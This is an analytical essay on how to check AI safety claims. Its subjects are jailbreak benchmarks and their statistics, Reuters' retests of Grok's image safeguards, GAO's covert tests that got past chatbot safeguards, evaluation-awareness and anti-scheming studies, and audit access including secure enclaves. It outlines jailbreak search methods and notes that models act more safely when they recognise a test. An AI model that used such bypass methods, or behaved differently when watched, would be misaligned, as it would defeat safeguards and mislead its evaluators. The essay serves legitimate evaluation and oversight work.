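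MLCommons planned to release version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in the first quarter of 2026, with hidden requests, a more accurate judge and public leaderboards. In February, MLCommons (2026) published a method for choosing attacks, labelled v0.7, with the words "This is not a Benchmark release". It listed image tests among the next steps. A 2026 document is titled *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, but in June the results page still showed only the anonymous v0.5 results, which are based on public requests.

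The v0.7 method could make a secret test easier to assess. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, warn that well-known styles of jailbreak dominate many test sets, which risks overfitting to familiar attacks. They classify attacks by how they manipulate the model and assign each prompt to exactly one category. If an evaluator published the number of prompts in each category, outsiders could see what the test covers without seeing the prompts.

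### Gray Swan's private benchmarks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does name the models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, lists results from 17 benchmarks and keeps the items private "so they stay out of training data". Two of the benchmarks measure how well safeguards withstand jailbreak attacks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons. The score is the "chance of a break within one attempt", so lower is better. Each benchmark covers 54 models, including these from November 2026:

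| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A low success rate per attempt gives limited protection against someone who keeps trying. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one biological break after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since some requests may fail every time, and a developer may suspend the account before any attempt succeeds.

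Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack anonymous models, and uses them as a source of attacks. In the competition of 16 to 27 November 2026, the share of attempts that broke the model ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These rates aren't comparable with those from the private benchmarks, because each attempt in the competition is a single message, while the private benchmarks include attacks that take several turns.

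The competition's 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, but only 1,179 people achieved a break. Those who did averaged 133 breaks each. A success rate averaged over all attackers is therefore a poor measure of what a skilled or persistent attacker can do.

The competitions may also weaken the secrecy of the private benchmarks. Participants can reuse or publish the attacks they wrote, and the developers of hosted models receive the attack messages. In its overview, Gray Swan describes the benchmark attacks as single-turn and multi-turn but doesn't say whether any use images.

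### The price of a reliable jailbreak

Another way to measure resistance is to keep attacking a model until something works and record the cost. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in July 2026 for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team looked for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that work on at least 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. The five domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

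The test had four steps:

1. The team collected 67 building blocks for attacks, mostly adapted from public sources. They can be combined in more than 100 million ways.
2. It assembled 1,000 attacks at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.
3. It tried every attack on eight requests per domain and dropped those that worked on fewer than half. The survivors faced 24 other requests per domain, with the same pass mark.
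4. It ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain and counted those that reached 75%.

The results for the four newest models were:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
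| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The basic calculation is:

average cost = cost of testing one attack ÷ share of attacks that work

As a hypothetical example, if testing an attack cost $10 and 20 of 1,000 attacks worked, finding a working one would cost $500 on average. If none of the 1,000 worked, the evaluator could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of attacks would work, so finding one would cost at least $3,300 on average. Timm and colleagues also correct for attacks that duplicate one another.

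In the last column, the $58 and $278 are therefore estimates, while the $14,000 is a lower limit. Sampling error alone means the $278 could be anywhere from about $180 to $440. The $14,000 depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried and what each one cost, so another 1,000 failed attacks would roughly double it even if the models stayed the same.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), says $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested". The technical report doesn't support this, because $58 is its average cost for an attack that is universal in at least one domain, and most of the attacks from the random search were universal in only one.

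The announcement also describes the conditions as identical. All four models faced the same attacks and requests, but some settings differed. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at medium reasoning effort in the first round, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ran at high. Timm and colleagues note that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so this difference should have helped the two models that broke. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had a lower limit on answer length, but that limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of its answers, so neither difference can explain the ranking.

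The test made little use of images. Some attacks presented the text of a request as a picture, but no request depended on what a photograph showed, and there is no separate score for images. The leaderboard is therefore weak evidence of whether a model recognises harmful pictures. MLCommons tested that ability more directly, but only on five unnamed systems.

### What "held" means

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood these attacks within this budget and under this definition of a universal attack. An attack that worked on 60% of the biological requests would not have counted, although an attacker might need only one answer.

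The judge's errors also made the definition stricter than it looks. On 600 human-labelled answers, the judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failures. If those mistakes were spread evenly, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests for the judge to count 75% as successes. The mistakes were probably not spread evenly, since hundreds of attacks reached the threshold, but Timm and colleagues accept that the test may have missed some universal jailbreaks.

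The attacker's skill changed the results much more than a moderate increase in budget would have. An attacker choosing at random would need to try an average of about 16 attacks to find a universal one for Grok 4.5, and about 56 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the expert's attacks, the averages were between one and two for Grok 4.5 and about two for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert's choices made no such difference for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and this is better evidence of those models' resistance to attack than the random search alone.

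However, the expert chose all 500 attacks without adapting them to any particular model. FAR.AI excluded attacks that use a model's replies to improve the next attempt, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test is deliberately not the hardest possible one. The announcement calls the result "not a certificate of safety".

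The price of finding a jailbreak also doesn't measure how much harm it can do. Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed rating jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy. FAR.AI's cost figure measures how hard a jailbreak is to find, and the 75% threshold covers part of its scope. But the judge checked only whether answers were specific and relevant, not whether they were correct or would have helped an attacker.

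### Why cost ages better than a pass rate

A pass rate on a fixed set of prompts becomes less useful as models improve. Once several models refuse 99% of the prompts, the test can barely distinguish between them, and developers have had more time to train each new model on the set. A measure of attack cost has no such ceiling. If one model costs $300 to break and its successor costs $30,000, the difference is clear even though both would refuse nearly every attack on an old list.

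A measure of attack cost can also reflect progress by attackers. When someone invents a better technique, the cost of breaking a model falls and the model is less protected, even though its pass rate on last year's prompts stays the same.

Measures of attack cost also need fresh attacks. FAR.AI can combine its building blocks in new ways for each release, so a developer gains little from blocking the exact prompts used in July. The team also rewrote most public techniques because it expected developers to have already patched widely shared prompts. A developer can still train against the building blocks themselves, which would raise the cost of attacks that use this toolkit but perhaps not of attacks that use other methods. The same problem arises when comparing old jailbreak prompts with new ones.

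The dollar cost of an attack depends on what developers charge. If xAI halved its prices, Grok 4.5 would become about half as expensive to break, even with the same safeguards. Evaluators should therefore also report the number of attempts. FAR.AI plans to revise its attacks over time, and it would need to run the old attacks alongside the new ones to show whether a change in cost came from the models or from the revised attacks.

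### Checking an evaluator's secret test

Readers have to trust the evaluator who runs a private test, much as they have to trust a developer about an unpublished internal test. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) raised this objection to outside groups' pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, because the wider community couldn't corroborate the results. They tested 24 models on five standard benchmarks instead. Anyone can repeat a test that uses public prompts, but developers can also train on those prompts.

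One compromise is to use both kinds of test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*, published on 1 December 2026, introduced a safety index that combines four public evaluations with the company's own adversarial test. Outsiders can at least repeat the public evaluations. If they get the same scores, that is some evidence of competent testing, though it doesn't verify the adversarial test.

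An evaluator can make the private part easier to check by publishing a dated cryptographic commitment before testing, as in the design with planted prompts. The commitment should cover the prompts, the grading instructions and the list of models, so that the evaluator can't quietly change the rules or drop an awkward result. MLCommons recommends keeping records for auditors, including a log of prompts, answers, times and model versions with a registry of hashes, the short codes used in such commitments.

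A commitment proves only that the prompts haven't changed. An independent auditor could check their quality by inspecting a random sample in confidence. If a tenth of the prompts were faulty, for example because the request was harmless, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

Once an evaluator retires a secret test set, it can allow a fuller check by publishing the prompts, the models' answers and the judge's verdicts, except for anything too dangerous to release. Readers can then compare the prompts with the original commitment and grade the answers themselves. The evaluator needs a replacement set by then.

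FAR.AI offers an unredacted report to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, who can use it to start repeating parts of the test sooner. It also gave that version to leading developers before publication, so the companies it tests already know some of the attacks.

A separate test with different attacks gives weaker but more independent support. The security vendor F5 reported in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 had entered the company's leaderboard at the top for security and Grok 4.5 at the bottom, which agrees with FAR.AI's ranking of those two. But rankings can change quickly. A later table in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 High third, so FAR.AI's result for Grok 4.5 is poor evidence about newer Grok models.

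Readers also need to know who pays the evaluator and who else has seen the prompts. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the organisations that have taken part in its working group, and employees of Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and Amazon co-wrote the v0.5 benchmark. Any participant who worked on the attacks would know what MLCommons withholds from other developers. FAR.AI does red-teaming work for leading AI companies. Gray Swan's tracker includes a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company appears to be scoring one of its own products alongside its competitors'.

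None of these ties shows that a result is wrong, and evaluators who work with developers may understand the systems better. But readers can look for signs of favouritism if evaluators name their customers. If customers' models, but not other developers' models, consistently ranked higher on an evaluator's private test than on other groups' tests, the evaluator would need to explain the difference.

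## Undercover tests and retests after an announced fix

An evaluator can check some safety claims without a secret test set. When a company announces that it has restricted a function, the evaluator knows from the announcement what to request, which product to test and from what date a failure counts. As with a universal claim, one reproducible failure refutes the claim. The January 2026 retests of Grok, xAI's chatbot, show that even a claim this narrow needs careful reading.

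### What X promised about Grok

On 14 January 2026 the social media platform X, which is tied to xAI and offers its chatbot Grok, announced new limits on sexualised images. For weeks, users had been getting Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. They could reach Grok by tagging its account in a public post on X, opening the Grok tab inside X, or using a separate Grok app. Gizmodo noted that the new rules for the account differed from those for the tab.

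The announcement, as quoted by Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, and by TechSpot, contained these measures:

| Interface | What X announced |
|---|---|
| The Grok account on X | No user can edit images of "real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis"; only paid subscribers can create or edit images at all |
| The Grok account and "Grok in X" | Nobody can generate images of real people in bikinis, underwear or similar clothing in places where that is illegal |
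| The separate Grok app | Not mentioned in these measures |

X said it had implemented measures "to prevent" the edits. That wording describes a purpose more than a result, but most readers took it as a promise that the edits would stop. The Washington Times (2026) said the announcement covered "the X version" of Grok and mentioned reports that the change had not yet taken effect.

Several early checks produced revealing images without contradicting X's promise. Molla, in *X says it's stopping Grok from putting real people in bikinis*, described a subscriber who asked Grok to put X's announcement "in a bikini". Grok posted a picture of a woman in a bikini, but she did not appear to be a real person, and the promise covered only real people. According to an article on techyes.pages.dev, reporters used a free account on the Grok app that same evening to make revealing images of a person, but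 X had promised nothing about the app.

A week later, Desmarais (2026) reported in *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* that a think tank had found nudity or sexual activity in most of the Grok content it analysed in mid-January. An image would count against X's promise only if it showed a real person, came from the Grok account and dated from after the announcement.

The most direct evidence against the promise is second-hand. *New Tests Find Musk's Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, says that the Indian outlet MediaNama saw Grok's X account continue to undress women in user-submitted photographs, though not consistently. If MediaNama is right, the restriction failed on the interface that X had named.

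### The Reuters retests

The news agency Reuters published a larger test on 3 February. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* introduces the investigation, and The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* gives the details. Nine reporters in the US and the UK uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another, which avoided involving strangers. They asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, often adding an invented story in which the person had not consented.

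| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The first round of tests began on the day the fix was announced, so a few failures might have occurred because the fix was still reaching users. That can't explain the failures in the second round, two weeks later.

Grok's lower rate in the second round is weak evidence of an improvement. If the prompts were independent, the 95% interval for the change in rate would run from a rise of about 3 percentage points to a fall of about 32. Some prompts were follow-ups in the same conversation, so the result is even less certain. Reuters could not determine whether the model, the policy or chance was responsible, and X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed. Reuters had asked for comment five days before the second round, so the companies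 knew somebody was testing.

In the first round, Grok complied with most requests even when the reporters warned it that the person in the picture was particularly vulnerable. Of the 45 successful prompts, 31 included this warning. The number of failed prompts that included it is not public, but only ten prompts failed in that round, so at least 31 of 41 prompts with the warning, or 76%, succeeded. In 17 of the 45 successful prompts, the reporters had said they would use the picture to degrade the person.

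The reporters sent identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, none of which produced an image. The comparison shows that other companies had found ways to block these requests, but the reporters mostly asked plainly for what they wanted, so it doesn't establish that the products would withstand a determined attacker. xAI did not address Reuters' detailed questions and repeatedly replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

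### One interface or another

The Reuters results do not refute X's promise about the Grok account, because the reporters used the chatbot. The Independent contrasts that chatbot with Grok's public account on X, which was "no longer producing the same flood of sexualised imagery". It doesn't specify whether the reporters reached the chatbot through the tab inside X or the separate app.

If the testers used the app, the announced measures did not apply. If they used the tab, the only relevant measure was the block in places where such images are illegal, and X did not list those places. A successful request in the tab would contradict the announcement only if the tester was somewhere the block should have applied.

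The results do refute the broader claim that Grok had stopped sexualising photographs of real people. Anyone who took X's announcement to mean this, including a regulator deciding whether to lift a ban, would have been wrong about the chatbot even if the restriction on the public account worked.

A retest can avoid this ambiguity if the evaluator sends the same prompts through every interface on the same day and records the account type, country and app version. Suppose that 40 of 50 prompts succeed through each of the three interfaces before a fix. If the later counts are 0 for the account, 38 for the tab and 40 for the app, the fix probably worked only where the company applied it. A single pooled rate would show only a drop from 80% to 52%.

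### GAO's covert tests

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling their developers (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). GAO identified these four as the most used platforms. It worked with experts to choose two scenarios, a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and tested each platform once.

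All four platforms produced information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack, each in under 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards at some point refused a request, removed information or suspended the account, but GAO got past them with common techniques. GAO checked the plans through research, site visits and interviews with experts, and found some mistakes. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that one platform had put roads in the wrong place.

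Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on GAO's report, describes the procedure:

1. Investigators opened individual subscriber accounts under the identities of ordinary people with little knowledge of AI.
2. They started with prewritten prompts from sources such as academic studies. These failed on all four platforms.
3. They improvised follow-ups based on each platform's answers.
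4. They planned to stop when a platform produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any.

The failure of the prewritten prompts is a reminder of how little a published set can reveal about an attacker who adapts.

### What four tests can support

GAO's results refute any claim that these products always blocked such requests in spring 2026. They are much weaker evidence of how often the safeguards fail, because one success in one test is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5% on that platform. GAO cautions that the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

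Readers can't use the results to rank the companies either. GAO identified the companies only by the letters A to D, and no platform was tested on both scenarios. Even if the companies were named, readers couldn't tell whether a difference came from the platform or the scenario. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to comparing the models.

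GAO counted a plan as viable if a person could probably carry it out, according to Brinsa. It did not build or attack anything, and it could not verify every step, for reasons of safety and time. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. Measuring the time saved would require a second group of testers with the same task and only a search engine.

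According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the test and judged that three fell short of its current policy. That is 0.9% of the responses, but GAO still got what it wanted from the conversation as a whole. Counting individual violations would miss harm that builds up across answers that each look acceptable.

Anthropic told GAO that it could not verify the findings but did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their products since the tests.

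Outsiders can't repeat GAO's test to check those improvements because GAO withheld the prompts. GAO could rerun the test, but ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO shared its findings with the companies on request. If the companies also learned the prompts, GAO would need to add new ones to check whether any repair works beyond the original attack.

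### Evaluation awareness

Undercover tests can also reduce the effect of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which is a problem for announced tests. If a model behaves more safely when it recognises a test, its score will overstate its safety in ordinary use. The clues that reveal a test can be as simple as an implausible name, a tidy scenario or a prompt copied from a benchmark.

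*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline and 0.5 for guessing. The experiment shows that models can spot a test when asked to, but not that they act differently as a result.

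*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025), a study by the evaluation group Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning to strengthen this awareness, and more common when they weakened it. Because the researchers changed the awareness themselves, this is much better evidence that it affects behaviour than a correlation would be.

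The study closest to jailbreak testing is *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), by Abdelnabi and Salem. They found internal activity associated with test awareness in open-weight models, then raised or lowered it and measured how often the models complied with harmful requests. The size and direction of the change in compliance differed between models, so an evaluator can't correct a refusal rate by assuming that every model is stricter during a test. The experiments used text, so they don't show how well a model can recognise a staged photograph.

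Covert testers such as GAO's give the developer fewer clues that a test is under way. They use ordinary accounts that don't identify them as evaluators, so the developer can't prepare a special version of the product or relax its account rules for them. They also test the finished product, including filters that a developer might turn off for an internal evaluation.

However, a model could still detect a test from an artificial prompt, even if the tester's identity is hidden. GAO began with published prompts, which a model could have recognised from its training data. A model might also have detected that the stories in the Reuters test were invented. Outsiders usually can't inspect a hosted product's internal activity, which would help them find out whether the model detected the test.

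Testers can still compare a request written like a benchmark item with a more natural version that has the same aim and level of detail. A difference in the responses would suggest that presentation matters, though the wording could affect the model for other reasons. If a model becomes stricter when it detects a test, that casts more doubt on good results than on bad ones. GAO obtained harmful plans, which would have been harder to get if the model had detected the test and become stricter.

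### Who can run undercover tests

Terms of service often forbid attempts to bypass safeguards, and a developer that detects such an attempt may close the account. One company suspended GAO's covert account after testing had ended, according to Brinsa. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the next day, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. An evaluator should therefore save every exchange outside the product as it happens.

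A graduate student who needs an account for other research has more to lose from suspension than a national audit office, which can absorb the loss and has the authority of Congress behind its work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and colleagues (2024) argued that fear of suspension or legal action discourages independent research. They asked developers for a legal commitment not to pursue good-faith researchers and a technical commitment to protect them from losing their accounts. They considered companies' own researcher access programmes an inadequate substitute, partly because the company chooses who takes part.

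The technical commitment can conflict with undercover testing. If researchers must register first, the developer knows which accounts belong to testers, and testers can't check whether suspensions work by using accounts that are exempt from them. A developer could instead agree to restore a suspended account once its owner shows that the testing was in good faith. The tester would stay anonymous during the test, and the evaluator could still record when the developer suspended the account.

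A company cannot exempt testers from criminal law. The Reuters reporters did not request full nudity or explicit sex acts, which might have fallen under US laws against abusive AI images, so their results don't show whether Grok would have produced such images. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal computer crime law. That policy does not stop a company from suing, and it was written for security flaws, so it may not cover someone who gets a chatbot to produce a prohibited picture.

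Generating sexual images of children can be a crime even when the purpose is to test a model. In November 2025 the UK government proposed changing the law to let authorised testers, including AI developers and child-protection organisations, check whether models can generate such material. Under such a law, evaluators without authorisation would still have to rely on authorised testers' results.

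## What disclosure and deeper access would add

Secret test sets and undercover tests can establish how a system behaves, but not why it behaves that way or what its developer trained it on. A developer could answer many of these questions without publishing its model or its data. For each kind of claim, the least it would have to disclose is roughly this:

| Claim | Least disclosure that would settle it |
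|---|---|
| "99% of answers on our test were safe" | The numbers of failures and trials, and the prompts, answers and grading instructions for an outside checker |
| "The model itself refuses, even without filters" | Access to the same model with its filters off |
| "It is safer because of our new training" | Two versions of the model that differ only in that training |
| "We did not train on these prompts" | A search of complete records from every stage of training |
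| "It is safer than the last release" | Fixed version identifiers for the models and filters, and continued access to both releases |
| "No attack will work" | Nothing available today, because even an evaluator with the weights can't try every input |

An evaluator who can switch off the filters can distinguish the requests the model refuses from those the filters block. In a hypothetical test, 10 of 1,000 harmful image requests succeed with the filters on and 400 succeed with them off. The model refuses 600 on its own, and the filters block another 390. To attribute some of those 600 refusals to a particular round of training, the evaluator would also need the version of the model from before that training.

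A search for jailbreak prompts would have to cover the pretraining text, the safety-training examples, the prompts used in reinforcement learning and the filters' own training data. It would also have to find close copies. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a passage word for word even when a search for matching runs of words finds no copy in its training data. A search for identical image files would likewise miss cropped or resized copies.

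Version identifiers are the easiest item in the table for developers to provide. They should cover the filters and the system prompt as well as the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* points out that continued access to older versions also makes it harder for a developer to publish only its best runs.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that an audit meant to give strong assurance needs more than queries. Their reasoning runs as follows:

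1. Nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so black-box auditors have to guess which ones will cause trouble. They can easily miss rare failures.
2. Black-box auditors can't study the model and its filters separately.
3. A developer that knows the test can change the system's behaviour on the test items and leave the underlying flaw in place.
4. Auditors with the weights can run stronger attacks, examine the model's internal activity, and train it further to find out whether safety training has only hidden a dangerous ability.
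5. Auditors with the training data, code and internal test results can trace a problem to its source and concentrate on what the developer didn't test.

Internal access may strengthen attacks (step 4) on a multimodal model's image inputs more than attacks on its text inputs. With the weights, an attack program can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the answer. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods work about as well on language models as those that use internal access.

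The weights could also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, the model would be unlikely to adjust its answers to the user's politics. But these methods are still imperfect, and a classifier might fail to find information that the model uses.

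Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that black-box access is the minimum an auditor needs. Two models can share training data, a training procedure, or an architecture and still behave very differently, so an auditor has to query the released model to learn how it behaves. Black-box access is the least intrusive way to do that. It protects trade secrets, and the same tests are easy to repeat and work on models with different designs.

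Black-box results may not match how a system behaves in practice, because an app and an API can give different answers and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Cen and Alur therefore go too far when they call these results "guaranteed to be faithful" to that behaviour. They themselves leave it to future work to ensure that audit evidence reflects the deployed system.

Both papers treat queries as useful but insufficient for some purposes, and both accept that queries can't reveal a developer's reasoning or practices. They differ on how often auditors need more. Cen and Alur consider full access to the training process "often unnecessary", while Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever an audit calls for close scrutiny. For the claims in the table, the access needed depends on the claim. Auditors can compare two releases using queries alone, but can't establish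 what was in the training data that way. A training record can show that a developer used a prompt, but auditors have to query the model to see how it now responds to that prompt.

Cen and Alur also explain that a developer gains nothing by providing evidence if the auditor presumes that its system complies until the evidence shows otherwise, but has a reason to help if the burden of proof is on the developer. A benchmark's organisers could apply the same idea to contamination by marking every score as "possibly contaminated" until the developer allowed a search of its records.

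### Results before and after safeguards

Developers can also publish more of what they measure. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a July 2025 proposal from FAR.AI by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, urged companies to report what a model can do before they add safety measures as well as how the protected system behaves. A protected system may give no dangerous help because its safeguards work or because the model knows too little to help. The difference matters if an attacker gets past the safeguards or steals the weights.

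The team illustrated the proposal with four models that are now old. It had no access to the unprotected versions, so it estimated their knowledge with chemistry questions mild enough to pass the safety filters. It then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied:

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests fulfilled |
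|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Only GPT-4o exceeded both thresholds set by Bowen and colleagues, 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, which they describe as arbitrary. Comparing o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro shows why both results should be reported. Both models refused most of the dangerous requests, but o1 knew much more chemistry, so more depended on its safeguards. Answering test questions is very different from helping someone make a weapon, and the case study wasn't a full safety evaluation.

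Current system cards follow the proposal unevenly. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 Instant and ChatGPT Images show part of what the safeguards contribute, while Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3.7 Flash reports only how the model's automated safety results differ from its predecessor's. Even OpenAI's comparison for GPT-5.5 Instant starts with a model that has already had safety training. A full account would give results before safety training, after it, and with the filters on.

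### What government testers have seen

Government institutes have had much deeper access than other outsiders. According to CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments*, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025. OpenAI gave the institute non-public prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its internal monitoring models. Anthropic let British and American government testers examine Claude at several stages of development, along with the classifiers meant to catch jailbreaks. CyberScoop reports that the companies also shared training data but doesn't specify which data, so it's unclear whether any jailbreak prompts were included.

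American government researchers found two weaknesses in OpenAI's agent that the company's engineers had at first thought nobody could exploit. The researchers combined them with a known technique and could take over another user's agent about half the time. At Anthropic, government testers found a universal jailbreak so severe that the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching them. Anthropic credits deeper access with more sophisticated discoveries. That is plausible, but no second team tested the same systems with only black-box access, so nobody knows how many of the problems such a team would have found.

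The public can verify little of this. The companies have described the collaboration and some of the problems it uncovered, but an outsider can't count the failed attacks or find out which weaknesses remain. A clean result is also weaker evidence when evaluators have little time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that the UK institute and Apollo Research each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

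A company or institute could publish more without revealing an attack. It could give the model version, the dates, the level of access, the numbers of attempts and successes, and whether the company could veto publication. Readers could then distinguish a short black-box check from a month's work on an unprotected model.

### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have good reasons to limit disclosure and access. A jailbreak prompt that one company has trained against may still work on another company's model, and a complete list of such prompts would help attackers find what the company had missed. Training records may also contain users' private conversations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* adds that a malicious evaluator could misuse a model that doesn't refuse harmful requests, and that leaked details of a filter's weaknesses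 could help attackers. Even output probabilities can help a competitor work out a model's size and design. Developers must also spend staff time supervising outside evaluators.

These are stronger reasons against publication than against confidential access. Financial auditors routinely see secrets under strict contracts, and international inspectors examine nuclear facilities on site. Casper and colleagues suggest that AI auditors could work on a developer's premises or through an interface that runs their tests without letting them copy the weights. They argue that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass know-how to competitors, because AI companies regularly try to hire one another's researchers.

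The reasons for secrecy hardly apply to the smallest disclosures, such as a version identifier or the number of prompts in a safety test, because an attacker learns almost nothing from them.

### Testing inside a secure environment

Confidential access usually requires one side to trust the other with its secrets. Either the developer sees the evaluator's prompts, or the evaluator gets the weights. A secure enclave, a protected computing environment that keeps its memory encrypted, reduces the trust that each side needs:

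1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud provider's computers. The encryption prevents the provider from reading what is inside.
2. The chip signs a hash of the software that the enclave is running. Both parties check that it matches the software they agreed on.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, releases only the agreed results and shuts down.

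*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, November 2026) reported using this method on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The prompts came from a reserve of AILuminate items that no model had processed. A second test used private prompts from Singapore's AI safety institute. A 2024 pilot had used the much older GPT-2 and five test items. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing overhead at under 5%. Legal agreements and code review were the main obstacles.

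The test still required a good deal of trust in Google. Its cloud service hosted the enclave, and its services signed and verified the report on what software was running. Some of its proprietary code also stayed closed to inspection, because rewriting it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI, the nonprofit that handled the AILuminate prompts, knowingly accepted this. Both parties also had to trust the chip makers. The paper's contribution is the procedure, and it gives no safety score for Gemini.

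The demonstration used a single graphics processor (GPU), but the largest models need many. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes newer hardware that also encrypts the connections between processors. Trask and colleagues list larger clusters as their next step.

An enclave can also tie a test result to an exact version of a model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that publishes a signed record of the model's hash, the test's hash and the score. If the developer also runs its public service in an enclave, users can later confirm that the tested model is the one answering, and so detect unannounced updates.

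Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B in an enclave on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. (The paper's introduction gives 21.7 times, but that figure matches the ratio for ordinary processors without the enclave.) The researchers expect a version on suitable GPUs to cost only about five times as much as unprotected inference.

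The same arrangement could let an auditor check training records against a secret test set without either side seeing the other's data. The developer would load its records, the auditor would load the test set, and an agreed program would return only the number of close matches from each stage of training.

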